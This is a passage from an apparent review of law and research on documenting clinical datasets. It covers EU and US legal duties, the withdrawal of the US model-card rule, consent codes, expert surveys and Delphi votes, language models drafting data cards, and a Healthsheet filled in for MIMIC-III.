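| GDPR | Organisation that decides how to use the data | Processing, security, risks, breaches | Data protection authority | Now |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Maker of the AI system | Origin, preparation and possible biases of training data | Authorities; buyers see a part | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
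| Health Data Space, description | Holder of health data | Source, scope and conditions of access | Anyone | From March 2029 |
| Health Data Space, label | Holder of publicly funded data | Quality, coverage and documentation | Prospective data users | From March 2029 |
| HIPAA | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | Waivers, security risks, some disclosures | Federal regulator; patients see a part | Now |
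| Common Rule | Ethics board | Findings behind a consent waiver | Federal inspectors | Now |
| US software certification | Developer of record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Users of the software | Until 28 December 2026 |
| FDA device review | Maker of the device | Evidence for the device, including its data | FDA; the public sees a summary | Now |

### European data protection law

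The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a clinical dataset, this is usually a hospital, a university or both, so the controller will often be the data custodian too. Article 30 requires the controller to keep a written record of its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, and the recipients. Where possible, the record also gives time limits for deletion and a general description of security measures. The controller must show this record to the data protection authority on request, but need not show it to patients or data users.

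In principle, the GDPR also fills the largest gap in the templates, which is breach history. Article 33 requires the controller to document every breach of personal data, its effects and the action taken. This record should therefore already exist for any European dataset that contains personal data, although outsiders have no right to read it. The controller must tell patients about a breach only if it is likely to put them at high risk.

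Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, and it lists large-scale use of health data as an example. The controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and how it will address those risks. European data protection authorities have advised controllers to consider publishing at least a summary, but the GDPR does not require it.

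A controller that relies on consent must be able to prove that people gave it. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using health data, and research can rely on others if national or EU law provides safeguards. A record that cites the research provision may be legally complete without showing what the hospital told its patients.

An exception in Article 14 is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring a public datasheet. An organisation that obtains personal data from someone else must normally inform the people concerned. In research, it can skip this if contacting them would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information public. That information covers the purposes of the processing, the legal ground, the source of the data and the storage period. A privacy notice on a university's website can satisfy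 this duty, so the information need not be included with the dataset.

None of these duties applies to anonymous data. Whether a dataset is anonymous depends on whether anyone could reasonably identify the people in it, not on what the curator believes. If a curator wrongly releases a dataset as anonymous, the data are still personal, and later users who decide how to use them must also keep records. Users who rely on the curator's description may not realise this.

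### The AI Act

The AI Act covers the same data by regulating the company that builds a product with them. Its Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation required for a high-risk AI system, uses the word "datasheets". The company must describe the training data in general terms, state their provenance, scope and main characteristics, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them.

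Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The maker must also address where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. This would reveal secondary use, at least to the authorities. But neither Article 10 nor Annex IV requires the wording of a consent form or an ethics board's reasons for a waiver.

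The Act goes further than the templates on bias. STANDING Together calls for reporting known or expected biases, while Article 10 obliges the maker to examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to identify gaps in the data. A maker that has never looked for biases therefore cannot comply by reporting that it knows of none. However, the Act does not define an adequate search. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, describe the practical side of this duty as "completely undefined" and propose a set of numerical measures, the Data Bias Profile, as a starting point. Until regulators or standards bodies define what is adequate, two companies could run very different checks and both report that they had examined their data.

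Examining data for bias may require sensitive details such as ethnicity. The 2024 text of the EU AI Act allowed makers of high-risk systems to use these details under strict conditions, including that they explain in writing why other data would not be enough. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment extends the legal basis for some of this work.

The same amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have begun to apply to stand-alone systems. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these dates apply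 to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 10 and the duty to draw up technical documentation. In the 2024 text, software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is a stand-alone system, while most diagnostic software counts as a medical device and so falls under the later date. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its maker changes the design significantly.

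When the duties apply, patients will see little of the documentation. The maker keeps the technical documentation for the authorities, which must protect trade secrets. Hospitals that buy the system receive instructions for use, with information about the training data "when appropriate". A public EU database will list stand-alone systems, but with only a brief description of the data each one uses.

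The Act affects curators only indirectly. A university that releases scans for research is not the maker of a high-risk system, but a company that wants to train a product on those scans will need to know where they came from. Commercial users may therefore press curators for better documentation.

### The European Health Data Space

Of these schemes, only the European Health Data Space will require holders of health data to describe their datasets publicly. Its legal basis, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), sets up national health data access bodies that decide who may use records for secondary purposes. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms.

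Article 77 requires each access body to publish a catalogue of the available datasets, with their source, scope, main characteristics and conditions of access. Hospitals and other data holders supply the descriptions and must check them at least once a year. The duty also covers non-personal data, according to the recitals in Europalov's *Det europeiske helsedataområdet* (2026), so a holder cannot avoid it by declaring a dataset anonymous. But individuals and very small firms are generally exempt, and someone who uploads a table of unknown origin to Kaggle is unlikely to register it with an access body.

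The European Commission set the minimum contents of a dataset description in an implementing regulation of 18 September 2026. The regulation uses HealthDCAT-AP as its framework, a standard set of machine-readable fields for describing health datasets. Earlier releases of HealthDCAT-AP had fields for the legal basis, the retention period and the population covered. These would help users find suitable data, but a legal basis is only a reference to a law. If the Harbour Eye Set were European, its description could cite the research provisions correctly without mentioning the poster in the waiting room.

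Article 78 adds a data quality and utility label, which is compulsory for datasets that a holder collected and processed with public funding and optional for others. In the Commission's 2022 draft, which *Article 56, Data quality and utility label* (2022) reproduces, the label's documentation part covered provenance, the data dictionary and the standards used. The adopted version also covers completeness, accuracy, how well the data represent the population, and links with other datasets. Holders must give the access body enough documentation to verify the label. The access body can revoke a label that proves inaccurate, and none of the voluntary templates has a comparable penalty.

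The label will indicate how mature the holder's quality management procedures are, including any examination for bias. A hospital with a good procedure could therefore receive a good rating even if the examination found serious problems, and the user would still need to ask for the findings.

According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*, the regulation came into force on 25 March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027. The rules on secondary use mostly apply from 26 March 2029, and for some data, such as genomic data, from 2031. TEHDAS2's *Guideline for data holders on data description* already explains which data fall under the duty and how to describe them. According to QUANTUM's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured*, an EU-funded project is developing the label.

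Patients will be able to opt out of secondary use, and access bodies must publish the permits they grant. So a patient could learn from public sources which datasets a hospital holds and which projects have received access, but not whether a particular project used her record.

### US privacy and research-ethics rules

American law imposes no general duty to describe a health dataset. HIPAA applies to most health-care providers, to insurers and to contractors that handle records for them. It generally does not apply to technology companies that collect health data directly from their users.

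The HIPAA Security Rule requires a written analysis of risks to electronic records, a means of recording activity in the systems that hold them, and documentation of security incidents. Organisations must keep the required documents for six years. The public sees only a list, published by the Department of Health and Human Services, of breaches that affect 500 or more people. The list is organised by institution, so a data user can learn that a hospital had a breach but may not be able to tell whether it involved the records in a particular dataset.

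To use identifiable records for research, a hospital normally needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. The waiver document must name the board, give the date, describe the information the researchers need and state that the project meets the legal criteria. The board can use a standard sentence to state that the criteria are met, without explaining its reasoning.

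The Common Rule requires more. Before waiving consent, the board must find and document that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the patients;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- they could not practicably do it with non-identifiable data, if they plan to use identifiable data;
- the waiver will not harm the patients' rights and welfare;
- the patients will receive further information afterwards, where appropriate.

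The published accounts of MIMIC-IV do not address all of these criteria. Later users explained its consent waiver by saying that the data were anonymous and that the project did not affect care. Those reasons concern risk and welfare, but they don't explain why the hospital could not practicably have asked the patients, which is the point a patient might most want to dispute. The review board's file may well contain an explanation, but the Common Rule opens such files to federal inspectors, not to data users.

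The Common Rule requires researchers running federally supported clinical trials to post a consent form on a government website after recruitment ends. The form must state whether researchers might remove identifiers and reuse the information without asking again. Users of trial data can therefore often check what participants read. Records from ordinary care usually have no such form.

HIPAA does not cover records that an organisation has de-identified, either by removing a fixed list of identifiers or by obtaining an expert's documented opinion that the risk of re-identification is very small. The Common Rule generally does not cover research on data that cannot readily be linked to a person, so a team that downloads such a dataset may not need a review board's decision.

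Patients can ask a hospital for a list of certain disclosures of their records over the previous six years, including research disclosures made under a waiver. The list does not include disclosures of de-identified data.

### The US label for predictive tools

For nearly two years, the United States had a binding rule that required documentation much more like a datasheet. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

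From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give users 31 "source attributes", a list often called a model card. These included who had built and funded the tool, its intended population and known risks, and how well it performed. For the training data, developers had to give the inclusion and exclusion criteria, describe how well the data represented different demographic groups, and explain how relevant the data were to the places where hospitals would use the tool. The rule did not require developers to describe patients' consent.

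ONC has now abolished the requirement in its final rule, HTI-5. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the rule removes developers' duties to display source attributes and to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers previously also had to post a public summary of that risk management, the only part a patient could easily have read.

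The agency's proposal, summarised in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes 14. The rule still removes the model card, although a large majority of public comments on the model card opposed its removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule.

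### What the FDA wants to know about data

The FDA reviews software only if it counts as a medical device, which excludes many of the decision-support tools inside health records. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency recommended that makers describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled their training and test data, and how they kept the two separate, a safeguard that the brain-tumour collections lacked. It also recommended that makers describe how well the data represent the intended patients by age, sex, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and how experts established the correct answers.

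FDA guidance does not bind makers, who may satisfy the law in another way, but a maker that leaves out the details it recommends risks questions and delay. The full application remains confidential, but the FDA publishes a summary for most devices it clears or approves. The draft guidance includes an example of a model card that makers could put in that summary, so a hospital may learn the composition of the test data if the maker chooses to disclose it. Because the guidance focuses on the device's safety and effectiveness, an application that follows it fully could still omit what patients knew about the use of their records.

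### Consent codes that a computer can read

Even when a curator knows exactly what patients or a board allowed, those permissions are often hard to find in a long document. The Data Use Ontology expresses them as standard codes. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international group that develops data-sharing standards, maintains the codes. One code gives the main permission, such as general research or research on a named disease, and other codes add conditions, such as ethics approval or use by non-profit organisations only.

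The board for the invented Harbour Eye Set allowed universities and companies to use the data to train models that detect diabetic eye disease. The curator could attach DUO:0000007, the code for disease-specific research, along with a term for diabetic eye disease from a medical vocabulary. When a company applies to train such a model, software compares the coded request with the coded permission and finds a match. A university that wants to study glaucoma gets no match and must seek new approval. If the board had excluded companies, the curator would also add DUO:0000045, which limits use to non-profit organisations, and the company's request would fail too.

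The vocabulary is hierarchical, so a request to study one form of diabetic eye disease would match a permission for the whole group. This lets a user search thousands of datasets without reading their consent forms. The codes also stay attached more easily than a PDF when someone merges datasets, if that person keeps the column of codes.

The result depends on the person who read the original document and chose the codes. DUO:0000015 forbids research on methods, including the development of algorithms, but if a dataset lacks that code, it is unclear whether training a commercial AI product counts as research on the disease. The codes also record which uses are permitted but not why, so a dataset can carry the same code whether its patients all signed a form or never heard of it. None of the laws described here requires curators to use the system.

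### The dispute over compulsory records

Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators adopted a joint resolution, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research*, on 15 September 2026. They urge governments to require by law that everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health has a system of governance and accountability based on risk assessment. They also call on developers to make sure that they know the provenance of their training data, that the data are lawfully sourced, and that they use accurate, representative and complete data. The resolution itself creates no legal duty, and its item on provenance does not cover publishing that information.

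Regulators want documentation because of the risks to patients. They warn that developers may train systems on illegally obtained data, that combining datasets can re-identify people, and that poorly represented groups may receive false diagnoses. A patient can rarely detect any of this. If a hospital never asked for her consent, she may not know the dataset exists. A regulator can demand a compulsory record on her behalf, and if the record is public, she, a journalist or a rival researcher can find the problem before the regulator does.

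Hospitals have their own interest in such records. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on the American rule pointed out that the main readers of model cards are the teams that buy software and oversee its safety. From 28 December, these teams will have to obtain the same facts by contract. A large hospital group can probably insist on them, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

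ONC argued against the requirement on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. At the proposal stage, it had also cited a lack of proven clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents lighter certification in general as a way to bring more competitors into the market and give developers more time for their customers' needs. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms without mentioning model cards.

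Documentation is a burden, especially for a small company or a hospital department with no one to do the paperwork, but the size of that burden is hard to establish. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, including the deletion of 14 criteria, most of them unrelated to AI, so it does not show what model cards cost. Low readership at the bedside is also weak evidence against model cards, because their main readers work in procurement.

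Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A full account of which hospitals supplied the data, how experts labelled them and which cases proved hardest could help a competitor build the same product. As a compromise, the Health Data Space requires holders to tell the access body which parts of a dataset contain trade secrets and to justify the protection they want. That seems better than blanket confidentiality, because much of what matters to patients, such as the text of a waiting-room poster, has little commercial value.

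### What curators may still leave unpublished

For a dataset built from ordinary care records, none of these laws requires the curator to publish the exact notice patients received, or to disclose that they received none. They also do not require the curator to publish the ethics board's reasons for waiving consent, or to say whether the board considered commercial use.

The same is true of the dataset's access logs, its full breach history and the group-by-group results of any search for bias. European controllers must record breaches, and makers of high-risk AI systems will have to examine their data for bias, but both can keep the details from the public. When a curator releases de-identified records in the United States, none of the American rules described here requires a public description of the dataset.

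## What curators and users say: interviews, surveys and experiments

The law lets curators leave much about a health dataset unpublished, so what outsiders learn depends largely on whether curators are willing to document it and whether anyone reads the documentation. Interviews and surveys can show what curators and users think they need, but finding out whether a datasheet changes what people do requires observing them as they use one.

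### What experts told the Healthsheet team

Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed 21 experts while developing the Healthsheet questionnaire. They emailed people in clinical, legal, technical and ethical fields and asked them to suggest others. Seven interviewees had clinical expertise and six did research on machine learning for health. Others worked in areas such as product management, privacy and data infrastructure. All interviewees received material to read at least three days in advance. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and three hours and included going through a draft of the questionnaire.

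Interviewees complained most often about scattered or missing information about the data, subjective labels, and unclear rules on who had been included. One had to ask a data provider whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the patient's own description. Another wanted to know whether a heart attack in the data meant a blood test result or a set of symptoms, because the definition can leave out women and people from ethnic minorities. Machine-learning researchers mostly raised dataset composition and versions, while clinicians talked more about device calibration, the hospitals involved and the criteria for taking part. A template written by only one of these groups would probably miss much of what the other needs.

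Participants disagreed over the draft's question about the demographic make-up of the curators' team. Most wanted to keep it. Four would have prioritised other subjects, such as labelling and inclusion criteria, and two of those four wanted to remove or change the question. One sceptic argued that a team's make-up may explain why a dataset exists on cystic fibrosis and not on sickle-cell disease, but that it helps very little in interpreting the data.

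All 21 interviewees said they would use Healthsheets if datasets came with them. The interviewers had asked them to imagine having the Healthsheets of all datasets, and then "would you use it to decide which dataset to work with". The answers may overstate how many would actually use them, because saying yes took no effort and the people asking had designed the form. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also report a gap between approval and action. *Datasheets for Datasets* had 574 citations when they wrote, but very few of the people citing it had produced a datasheet.

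The interviewees were more sceptical about writing the documentation. Many acknowledged that curators get little in return. One said, "we don't have good incentives in place right now to give people credit", and another said that universities give publications more weight than shared data when deciding on promotions. A third imagined having created a very odd dataset and said, "I kind of want to hide that a bit or bury it". This person hoped nobody would do that but could picture it happening, and thought regulation might one day make documentation compulsory.

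Interviews like these are useful for uncovering problems that a form's designers had not thought of. They cannot show how common a problem is, especially when participants recruit one another and so may share interests and opinions. For example, the remark about burying an odd dataset reveals a motive, but not how many curators act on it. The team did not recruit patients as a group, although it suggests that involving them could greatly improve the questionnaire. The interviews therefore show what professionals want to know about consent, which may differ from what a patient would want them to know.

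### How the STANDING Together items survived the vote

STANDING Together, which gave patients and members of the public a vote, began with a review of existing standards and a survey of experts. Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023) describe both in *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*. The experts generally favoured robust guidelines but had mixed views on how to put them into practice.

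The team turned this material into 30 draft items and applied the Delphi method, in which a panel answers a series of questionnaires and the organisers revise the text between rounds. In the first online round, in autumn 2022, 194 people rated every item on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". The second round, with 106 people, covered the revised items. In the third, 71 people voted on just one item, which had emerged late from a public consultation. Finally, 26 people met in Birmingham, England, for two days in June 2023 to discuss and vote on 32 items.

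The rules for the online rounds strongly favoured keeping items. Alderman and colleagues had decided in advance to drop an item only if at least 75% of respondents chose "probably exclude" or "definitely exclude", which meant 146 of the 194 people in the first round if all of them answered. An item that two thirds of them opposed would have stayed in. No item reached the threshold for removal in any round.

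At the meeting, items were no longer kept by default. Each needed at least 70% of the votes in its favour, and a vote was void if 10% or more of the participants abstained. With all 26 people voting for or against, eight opponents could remove an item. The participants removed three items, leaving the 29 recommendations.

Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that survey fatigue may have affected the online rounds, since respondents faced with a long list may accept most items without examining them critically. To reduce the burden, the team used visual aids and made the survey easier to follow. No items were rejected online, which could reflect fatigue. It could also reflect the high threshold for rejection, because specialists had drawn the shortlist from published standards and it was unlikely to contain much that three quarters of volunteers would reject. The outcome alone isn't enough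 to distinguish between these explanations.

A few confident speakers can sway the rest of a meeting. Seven of the 26 voters came from the project's working group or its patient and public committee, but the other 19 had played no part in designing the study. The organisers gave everyone the results of the anonymous online rounds before the meeting, which may have made those results harder for a strong speaker to override.

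Participants in the project's Delphi rounds came from 25 countries; the figure of 58 countries includes people who looked at the drafts on the project's website. Delphi participants needed internet access and English, and were not paid. On average, about 16% were members of the public, and about 31% were computer and data scientists, the largest named group.

Such a process measures agreement among people who chose to take part. The participants agreed that curators should report what patients were told, which gives journals and funders good grounds to demand it. But the votes don't show whether a typical hospital could find that information, or whether a company would change its plans after reading it.

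### Which fields matter to whom

Bottomly, Suciu and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Data Manifest*, tried to find out which parts of dataset documentation matter to people in different jobs. They reviewed the datasheet, the data card, Healthsheet and DescribeML, a tool for describing machine-learning datasets, and matched the last three field by field. Even basic terms made this harder, since an "instance" was a group of attributes in DescribeML but a single observation in the other two. The matching produced 136 distinct fields, which the team cut to 100 by merging related ones and dropping those that belonged in model documentation.

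They then surveyed a network of researchers at five academic medical centres who study why cancers return or resist treatment. To save time, they left out 17 fields of general information and asked participants to rate the other 83. Twenty-seven people took part, but the team excluded four for answering too few questions. Three of the remaining 23 had never heard of common ideas in data management and skipped the ratings, so the scores come from 20 people.

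Participants described themselves as clinician scientists, bench scientists (who work in laboratories), data managers or computational researchers. Only four were data managers and five were bench scientists, so Bottomly and colleagues merged the four roles into two groups for comparison, one that mostly produces data and one that mostly manages or analyses them. A field scored 5 points if rated "essential", 3 if "less essential", and 0 if non-essential or redundant. The team counted a field as relevant to a group if its average score in that group was at least 4.

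| Who found the field relevant | Number of fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 27 | Dates of the last update and the next one |
| Data managers and computational researchers only | 21 | Types of future update; agreement between labellers |
| Bench and clinician scientists only | 6 | Suitable uses; unsuitable uses; what the labels are |
| Neither group | 29 | Distribution of sensitive personal attributes |

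Agreement between labellers produced one of the largest differences in ratings. Bench and clinician scientists gave it an average below 3. Bottomly and colleagues suggest that these scientists may regard disagreement as commonplace, because interpreting medical images and similar data is often subjective. That is a good reason to report disagreement, because an engineer who receives a single label per image can't allow for differences of opinion that a radiologist may already know about, such as over a shadow on a lung.

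The last row is more worrying for the detection of bias. Neither group thought it important to show how sensitive attributes are distributed, although this is where a user might learn that a dataset contains very few Black patients. The wording suggested bar charts and histograms, so some participants may have been rejecting the charts rather than the information. The team argues against the field because such plots make a document larger and harder for a computer to process, but a plain table of counts would avoid both problems. In any case, polling researchers is a poor way to choose the bias fields, because the people whom a dataset underrepresents have no say in it.

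Many participants also did not understand what they were rating. The field for dates of updates averaged a perfect 5 in both groups, but the average excluded the quarter of data managers and computational researchers who found the field unclear. Only 12 of the 27 fields that both groups considered relevant were clear to at least 95% of each group. Bottomly and colleagues reworded 32 fields as a result. This may be the survey's most useful outcome, because curators will fill in a field inconsistently if researchers who work with such data every day cannot tell what it means.

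The results are fragile. In a group of ten, one person who switches from "essential" to "non-essential" shifts the average by half a point, enough to move many fields across the cut-off of 4. The team also chose that cut-off after looking at the distribution of scores. They call the study formative and plan larger ones outside their network.

### Giving engineers a datasheet

None of these participants had to pick a dataset or build a model. Karen Boyd's 2021 paper, *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, reports a more direct test. Boyd gave 23 participants a dataset with known ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a machine-learning task. Eleven also received a datasheet. They consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the 12 without one.

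This is better evidence than a promise to read Healthsheets, because it records what people did with a document in front of them. It is still far from showing that datasheets make medical models safer. With 23 participants, a few unusually talkative people could affect the comparison. Thinking aloud encourages people to voice doubts they might ignore at work under a deadline, and mentioning a problem is easier than giving up a convenient dataset because of it. The result also depends on a datasheet that helps readers find the problems, so it may not apply to one that lists "consent waived" without explanation.

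An experiment on health data could vary what the documentation says as well as whether participants receive it. Researchers could give engineers at several companies the photographs in the invented Harbour Eye Set, half of them with the weak consent entry and half with the full one. They would ask the engineers to plan a product that detects glaucoma, a use outside the ethics board's approval, and count how many in each group stopped to seek a new approval. In a similar test using the algorithm that took past costs as a stand-in for medical need, researchers could count how many teams chose a different label after reading a warning about that stand-in.

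### The objection about burden

The main objection to this documentation is that curators don't have time for it. Bottomly and colleagues expected people to need up to 45 minutes just to rate their fields, and answering them for a real dataset would involve asking colleagues, finding old approvals and checking counts. Most of their respondents said several people shared the documentation work, which can mean that no one person has all the information. Alderman and colleagues accept that small teams and lone researchers will struggle to find the resources, and call on funders to pay for the work.

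Bottomly and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of machine-learning practitioners by Heger and others, which found that templates often did not suit the data and that people documented datasets ad hoc, outside their normal tools. The practitioners' needs included a clear target audience and an explicit connection between the questions and responsible AI. Even curators with enough time are likely to skip a question, such as the make of a scanner, if they cannot see why anyone would want the answer.

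Some of the work of documenting a dataset is offset by time saved later. One Healthsheet interviewee received about ten emails a day asking where to find things in a dataset, and another expected that teams without a central document would have to answer the same questions repeatedly. The benefit is greatest for popular datasets whose curators are still available to answer questions, while a hospital team that uploads its files once and moves on to other work saves little by documenting them.

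Role-specific forms are a more general remedy. The Biomedical Data Manifest keeps the 54 fields that at least one group found relevant and adds the 17 general ones. The resulting 71-field template is still long, but follow-up questions appear only when an earlier answer makes them necessary, so a curator can skip whole groups of questions. Readers can filter the finished document so that a clinician sees the intended uses first and a computational researcher sees how the data have changed.

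Filtering the documentation for each reader seems harmless, since the hidden answers still exist. Letting each role decide what to write would be riskier, because the people in this survey who were closest to the patients and samples cared least about labeller agreement, which often only they could report. A hospital could avoid this by assigning each question to someone who knows the answer: the clinician describes the labels, the data manager describes the updates, and whoever dealt with the ethics board describes the consent. Bottomly and colleagues similarly recommend dividing responsibilities according to people's skills.

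One interviewee said curators need "either a carrot or stick". Credit could make the work more attractive. Bottomly and colleagues propose giving each document a permanent identifier, so that its authors can list it in grant applications and progress reports as they would a paper. A different interviewee, the one who complained about promotions, wanted committees to ask how many datasets a researcher had shared. Either change would reward people for producing a document, but not for being frank in it, and a curator with something to hide may gain more from a polished datasheet that leaves it out. A journal or funder would need to require specific answers from that curator and have someone check them.

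### What a language model can draft

The newest reply to the objection is to have a language model write the documentation. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on drafting data cards and model cards from the research paper alone. They compared each draft with a reference card that other models had compiled from the paper, the code repository and the page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Their benchmark contains 2,541 such cases.

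For data cards, the best model filled in 70% of the fields completed in the reference card, and the weakest filled in 28%. A completed field can still be wrong, so three other models graded a sample of the drafts for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The ten models' averages ranged from 3.10 to 4.31. The top model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have inflated its results.

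The drafts had the largest gaps on topics that require the most care with health data. Averaged across the models, they covered more than 70% of explicit technical facts, such as a model's details and performance, but less than half of the material on ethical considerations and maintenance. Every model's data cards also received lower grades for quality than its model cards. The researchers attribute this to papers, which usually describe datasets briefly and say little about privacy, security or maintenance.

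A second benchmark is a reason for caution about the grades. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) built a system that repeatedly searches a paper and its Hugging Face page for each field. Two language models gave its data cards average grades of 4.47 and 4.48 out of 5, while each gave 4.31 to cards prepared by human annotators. Two groups of master's students instead rated the human cards higher. On accuracy, both groups gave the human cards 3.57, while one gave the system's cards 3.31 and the other gave them 2.60. One of the model judges had also written the system's cards, and models may give higher grades to text like their own, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the other model also graded the system's cards higher.

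Neither benchmark focuses on health data, and the models in them date from 2025 and are mostly small. Today's leading models are much stronger and would probably overlook fewer facts scattered through a long paper. But no improvement in reading can recover a fact that nobody wrote down. For a clinical dataset, unless some document states them, a model cannot know:

- what patients were told about the use of their data, and in what words;
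- why an ethics board waived consent, and whether it considered commercial use;
- how many patients objected or withdrew, and what happened to their records;
- how long the hospital promised to keep the data;
- who is responsible for the dataset now;
- whether anyone assessed the risks to patients, or obtained the data without permission.

Even well-known datasets have these blanks. Rostamzadeh and colleagues searched official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles for information on MIMIC-III, but could not find out whether anyone had notified the patients or analysed the potential impact on them, or whether there was a limit on how long the data would be kept. A model given the same sources should mark these items as unknown.

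An automated documentation tool may fill empty fields with plausible text that isn't true of the dataset. When *AdaQE-CG* finds nothing for a field, it is designed to look for similar datasets with good cards and compose an entry from theirs. Its rules forbid copying details that belong to one dataset, such as a contact address, but allow it to borrow limitations and intended uses. They also allow it to borrow ethical considerations, which the researchers treat as broadly applicable. In their published examples, a label marks the borrowed entries. A borrowed sentence about consent could easily be false, and if the label disappeared when someone copied the card, a reader would have no reason to doubt it. Any such system for health data should treat consent, ethics approval and retention as facts about a single dataset and leave those fields empty unless a source states them.

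A model can help a curator far more if it has the right sources. The hospital may hold the ethics application, the board's letter, the consent form and a list of withdrawals, none of which appear in the published paper. A model running on the hospital's own computers could use these to draft the consent entry, quoting the passage behind each statement, and someone who knew the project could check the draft. *MetaGAI* likewise recommends treating generated cards as preliminary drafts that need human oversight.

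If Gebru and colleagues are right that writing the answers makes curators reflect on their choices, even an accurate automated draft would reduce that reflection. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give an example from outside medicine. When Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models, they discovered several thousand duplicates and a marked skew towards certain genres. Software can count duplicates, patients and missing values faster than any curator, but the curator should have to answer personally whether the patients would have expected this use of their records.

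## What happens when a datasheet is filled in for a real clinical dataset

Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested their questionnaire by filling it in for MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. It holds the records of 46,520 intensive care patients treated at the same Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers had no part in building the dataset, so they relied on public sources, like any other data user. They chose MIMIC-III partly because it was already so well documented, and a typical hospital dataset would probably have left more gaps.

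### What outsiders could find out about MIMIC-III

The completed Healthsheet names two ethics boards that approved the project, one at the hospital and one at MIT, but gives no date, reference number or link for the approvals. The team says the consent requirement was waived because the project did not affect clinical care and the curators had de-identified the records. Later users of MIMIC-IV gave much the same reasons. These reasons don't explain why it would have been impracticable for the hospital to ask the patients.

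The next question is how patients can revoke their consent. The team answered that the question did not apply because no patients had given consent. That is a correct use of the form, but a former patient who objects to the dataset still can't tell whether the curators would remove her records.

The datasheet also leaves unclear whether a company may use the data. Under discouraged uses, the team wrote "No commercialization" and quoted a licence term that limits the data to scientific research. The term does not mention companies, which also do scientific research. In a later field, the team wrote that there was no official ban on any specific task.

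The team could not find out which devices had measured the patients' heart rates or other vital signs, so users have no model numbers to check against later reports of faults. Two answers in the datasheet list CareVue and MetaVision as the systems the data came from, but one describes them as bedside monitors and the other as information systems, which store measurements that other equipment makes.

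The sheet gives the share of patients in each ethnic group and of each sex, but the team could not easily find out who had assigned these categories or whether patients knew the categories were being used. The sheet also describes the gender field as "genotypical sex", but it gives no evidence that the field is based on patients' chromosomes, which hospitals rarely test.

### Ten questions without an answer

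For ten questions, the team answered only that it could not find the information. This count includes only questions printed under their own heading and excludes those the team considered inapplicable or partly answered.

| Subject | Questions without an answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of patients | Notice to patients; impact analysis; retention limit | 3 |
| Checks and curators | Past audits; curators' backgrounds | 2 |
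| Access to the study | Accessibility measures; inclusion criteria | 2 |
| Measurement and storage | Devices; unprocessed data | 2 |
| Legal restrictions | Export controls and similar rules | 1 |

The question on inclusion criteria applies only to data from a clinical study, which MIMIC-III is not, so a stricter count would give a total of nine. Six other answers have acknowledged gaps, such as which languages staff used with patients and what happens when the curators withdraw an old version. The section on labels is blank because MIMIC-III has none.

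The Healthsheet has 83 questions, according to *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The ten gaps are a small share of these, but they include the three questions on the treatment of patients, which would matter most to someone who had just learned of the waiver. A completeness score would give those three questions no more weight than the one on export controls.

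These gaps don't prove that the hospital did nothing. It may, for example, have put up a notice in every ward that no one mentioned online. For three of the ten questions, including the one on audits, the team wrote only that it could not "easily" find the information.

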